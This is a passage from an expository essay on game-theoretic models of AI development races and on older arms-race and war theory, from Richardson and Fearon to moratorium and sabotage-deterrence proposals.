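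The economist Li Gan models such an agreement in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but a lab that finishes sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. The model covers the period from when AI can automate AI engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule set to maximise their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the risk is 6%.

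The accord does not slow the race in this model, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Its audits could still reduce the risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls substantially, to about 54%, even though the labs also put more into capability research. The same safety effort under a common rule would reduce it to about 4%. If a single lab slows to the common-rule pace while the others respond as they like, the risk falls only to 57%.

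Gan stresses that these numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that labs choose to race at that speed. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. This conclusion depends on the assumption that each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so no lab can respond if another cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and some of them sustain a voluntary slowdown. A voluntary limit on speed might therefore work if companies could check that others were complying. The accord does little to help them check, since it does not require companies to publish their audit results.

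The accord leaves open whether its steps will later become law. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them. Gan points out that a law that only made the accord's four layers binding would still leave each lab free to choose its own speed.

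## How racing leads to conflict, and how arms-race theory differs

A company that distrusts its rivals can speed up or neglect safety, but a state can also go to war. The two founding works contain little about war. In the 2016 model, teams cannot attack each other, and the level of enmity between them is fixed. If racing made rivals more hostile, the danger would be greater than the model predicts, since higher enmity raises the risk of disaster.

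Askell and colleagues list military conflict among AI's "structural risks", along with joblessness and threats to political institutions. They also warn that needlessly adversarial talk about AI development could become self-fulfilling, because a loss of trust on one side tends to cause a loss of trust on the other. Their paper does not model military conflict or this loss of trust.

The idea of structural risk comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). A technology can do harm even if nobody misuses it and it works as intended, because it changes people's incentives. One example is the European railways of 1914. Their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped cause the First World War.

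Competition also affects technology. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian whom it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake, fearing that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. The safety researchers' models describe this kind of pressure but leave out the effect of AI on relations between states. For instance, AI might help a state find an enemy's hidden missiles and submarines. The enemy might then escalate first in a crisis, for fear of losing its ability to retaliate, and the resulting war could be fought without any AI.

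### Why rivals arm

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, described arms races with two equations. If x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. Each side arms faster the more arms its rival has (k and l) and slower the more its own arms cost (a and b). Grievances that would lead each side to arm anyway are represented by g and h. *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (Richardson, 1951) explains that the equations don't specify nations because the motives are supposed to be common to mankind.

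The outcome depends on whether fear or cost is stronger. The table shows two identical sides that start with no arms and have g = h = 1.

| | Arms at time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost stronger (k = l = 1, a = b = 2) | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.95 | levels off at 1 |
| Fear stronger (k = l = 2, a = b = 1) | 1.7 | 6.4 | 19.1 | grows without limit |

In the stable case, each side's arms level off at twice the 0.5 they would have reached if it had ignored the other. Richardson tested the equations on the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. But the equations assume that neither side looks ahead, and they don't explain why a runaway race should end in war instead of bankruptcy or a treaty.

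*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why states that want only safety may still react to each other's arms. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but a state usually can't protect itself without alarming other states. Many of the means by which it protects itself make them less secure, a problem known as the security dilemma.

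States can also fail to see that they have a choice. A 1903 British army memorandum about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared the results if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did. It recommended building but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

Jervis's conditions for cooperation are almost the same as the five factors that Askell and colleagues later listed for companies. He gives most weight to how much a state loses if it cooperates and others do not. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, so it could wait to see whether a troublemaker on the Continent was dangerous. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and could not wait, so it interfered in other states' affairs. American advisers disagreed about the same kind of risk when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of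 a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time, while supporters thought this would be catastrophic.

The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is the standard example. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping, but the same fleet could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. The case is useful for studying how fear between rivals escalates and why a state might want to strike before its rival catches up. It is of little use for studying weapons that endanger their own builders, because a badly designed battleship could drown its crew but could not destroy the country that launched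 it.

### Why rivals fight

Fear explains why states arm, but not why they go to war. War harms both sides, so both should prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives two main reasons why rational states may still fail to settle. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

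The second problem can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon's model has infinitely many periods, but two are enough to show how it works. Suppose that two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period, and that:

- the declining state would win a war now with probability 0.7, but a war next period with probability only 0.2
- the winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on
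- war costs each side 0.1 for every period that remains
- the rising state proposes how to divide the prize, and the declining state accepts or fights

Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state will later offer it only what it could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Even if the rising state gives up the whole first prize, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the declining state attacks.

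Both states would gain from a binding agreement. If the declining state received 1 now and 0.3 later, it would have a total of 1.3, and the rising state would have 0.7, compared with 0.4 from war. But in the second period, the rising state would have no reason to hand over more than 0.1, and no court could force it to. The declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear an attack.

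Speed therefore affects the risk of war as well as the risk of accidents. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.3, peace would be worth up to 1.2 to that state, and it would have no reason to attack. A rising state can thus protect itself by limiting its own growth, and Fearon suggests that this is one way to understand the old European practice of compensating rivals for territorial gains. But Fearon doubts that the preventive motive alone caused the First World War. Fear of growing Russian power made German leaders more willing to risk war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

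A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. Suppose that each state would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked and 0.3 if its rival did, and that each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Each state then expects 0.6 from attacking, but they have only 1 to divide, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare, and that a first-strike advantage more often raises the risk of war by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would keep. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive war and pre-emptive attack.

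*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's account to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It concludes that both of Fearon's problems, especially the second, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The argument depends on how much power superintelligence would bring, and how suddenly. If rivals expected to catch up within months, they would have much less reason to fight.

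### How the two kinds of model differ

The table compares the safety researchers' basic models with the older theory of arms races.

| | Safety researchers' models | Arms-race theory |
|---|---|---|
| Who plays | Companies, research teams or states | States |
| What they choose | How much care to take, or how fast to develop | How much to arm, what to demand and whether to fight |
| Where the harm comes from | An unsafe system | Arms spending and war |
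| What hurts the loser | Mainly an accident, though it may also mind the rival's success | The winner's power, or the war itself |
| What information does | Knowing rivals' capabilities can increase corner-cutting | Hidden strength can prevent a settlement |
| What ends the race | Usually a successful system or a disaster | A stable balance, an agreement, exhaustion or war |

The two families of models can have opposite implications for sharing information. In the 2016 model, more openness can make an accident more likely, but it might have prevented the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed its claims, and revealing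 its plans would have made them less likely to work.

But openness doesn't remove the motive for preventive war. In the two-period example, both states know exactly how strong they are and will be, and they fight anyway. A state that proved its AI programme was about to succeed might provoke the attack it hoped to avoid.

Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) is closer to the AI models than most of the older work, because the states it models compete by researching better weapons. But it still examines military advantage, not the danger a new weapon poses to the state that builds it.

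### Whether arms races lead to war

Political scientists have counted past disputes to try to determine whether arms races make war more likely. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, but in only 3 of the other 71.

Critics objected that Wallace had split each world war into many separate wars between pairs of states, which greatly inflated the number of cases in which an arms race led to war. Paul Diehl's 1983 reanalysis also measured arms races differently, and the link between arms races and war largely disappeared. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and about three quarters of the wars followed no such build-up. Susan Sample compared the competing measures in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*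 (1997) and again found that disputes were more likely to escalate if both sides had been building up their forces.

The link is probably real but much weaker than Wallace's figures suggest. It is also hard to interpret, because states that expect a war have good reason to arm for it. These studies measure military build-ups, so they are at best indirect evidence about a race to develop a new technology.

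### When the loser may gamble

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race over time between two states. Each state's knowledge of a technology rises by chance through three levels. In every period, a state can wait or try to use the technology to win a lasting strategic advantage. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, until the state reaches the third level and can use the technology safely. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1.

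One disaster they consider is a war that starts because an AI system wrongly reports that an attack is coming. War therefore enters the model mainly as a kind of accident. The danger depends on how hostile the states are and on how well the laggard's technology works:

| Hostility | Laggard's technology | What the laggard does | More dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak or strong | Waits until the technology is safe | Neither |
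| Moderate | Weak or strong | Waits unless it catches up | A close race |
| High | Weak | Waits unless it catches up | A close race |
| High | Strong | Gambles at once | A race with a clear leader |

Low hostility prevents the danger, as an example with two tied states shows. If both wait for the safe version, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose e/2. Suppose that trying a less powerful version now would end the race with probability 1/8, including a 1% chance of disaster. The attempt reduces the expected loss from a rival's victory by e/16 but adds an expected loss of 0.01 from disaster, so it is worth making only if e is above 0.16.

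A laggard has more reason to gamble, because waiting will probably mean losing. It also has to use a technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance with less risk. This pattern is closer to the race experiment, in which trailing players seemed to take more risks, than to the 2016 model with public information.

The leader may respond by using its own technology early, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare this with the motive for preventive attack.

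They also find that safety research can make disaster more likely. In one example with e = 0.3, neither state uses the most powerful version available to it if each use carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. If the risk is below about 17%, both use it at every stage. An advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall. A much larger advance would still help, and so would lower hostility, which never increases the risk in this model. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a partial safety advance until they can reduce the risk substantially.

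### When a state would rather pause

If a disaster is bad enough, a state may prefer to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives two states a choice between racing towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make it safe. Unlike the 2016 model, it allows a catastrophe to be far worse than losing. The cost of a catastrophe, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1. Four situations can arise:

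- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it.
- **Safe harmony:** both states pause.

A simplified calculation shows how large C may have to be. Suppose the two states are equally capable, losing is worth nothing, and a state that races alone wins 90% of the time. If only the winner's safety matters, racing against a state that pauses is worth 0.765 − 0.135C, while joining the pause is worth 0.5. So each state will join a pause once C is above about 2. But if the other state is racing, pausing is worthwhile only when C is above about 22.

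The gap is so wide because a state that pauses alone hardly reduces the danger, since its rival will probably win and may cause the catastrophe anyway. Between 2 and 22, a moratorium is in both states' interest, but only if each trusts the other to keep it.

The paper argues that such a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. It cites a 2023 call for a six-month pause that more than 30,000 people signed, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is shown to be safe. Both are only indirect evidence about C, which depends on how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. Two of the paper's authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call and has since campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

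### Deterrence by sabotage

The states in that model have no way to stop a rival that refuses to pause. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that real states do. A state that raced to build superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because it might dominate them if it succeeded, and they might all suffer if it lost control of the system. Its rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

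The proposal uses the motive for preventive war to keep the peace. In Fearon's terms, it works if states can stop a sudden shift in power by means much less damaging than war. A state then has little reason to start a project that it expects others to stop.

A leading objection is that rivals might not recognise a dash in time, or might see one where none exists. Nuclear programmes have raised the same problem. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that observes a rival's weapons programme imperfectly and waits to attack until success seems imminent. The rival sometimes gets the weapon unexpectedly, and the state may also attack by mistake. They report that historical evidence fits the model, and that the progress of nuclear programmes and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most outcomes.

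AI development is probably harder to monitor than a nuclear weapons programme. The same data centres can serve ordinary customers and train a dangerous system, and an important advance may be a better algorithm, which satellites cannot detect. Better monitoring may not solve this problem, since Bas and Coe find that it can sometimes encourage states to seek nuclear weapons, as can measures that delay their programmes.
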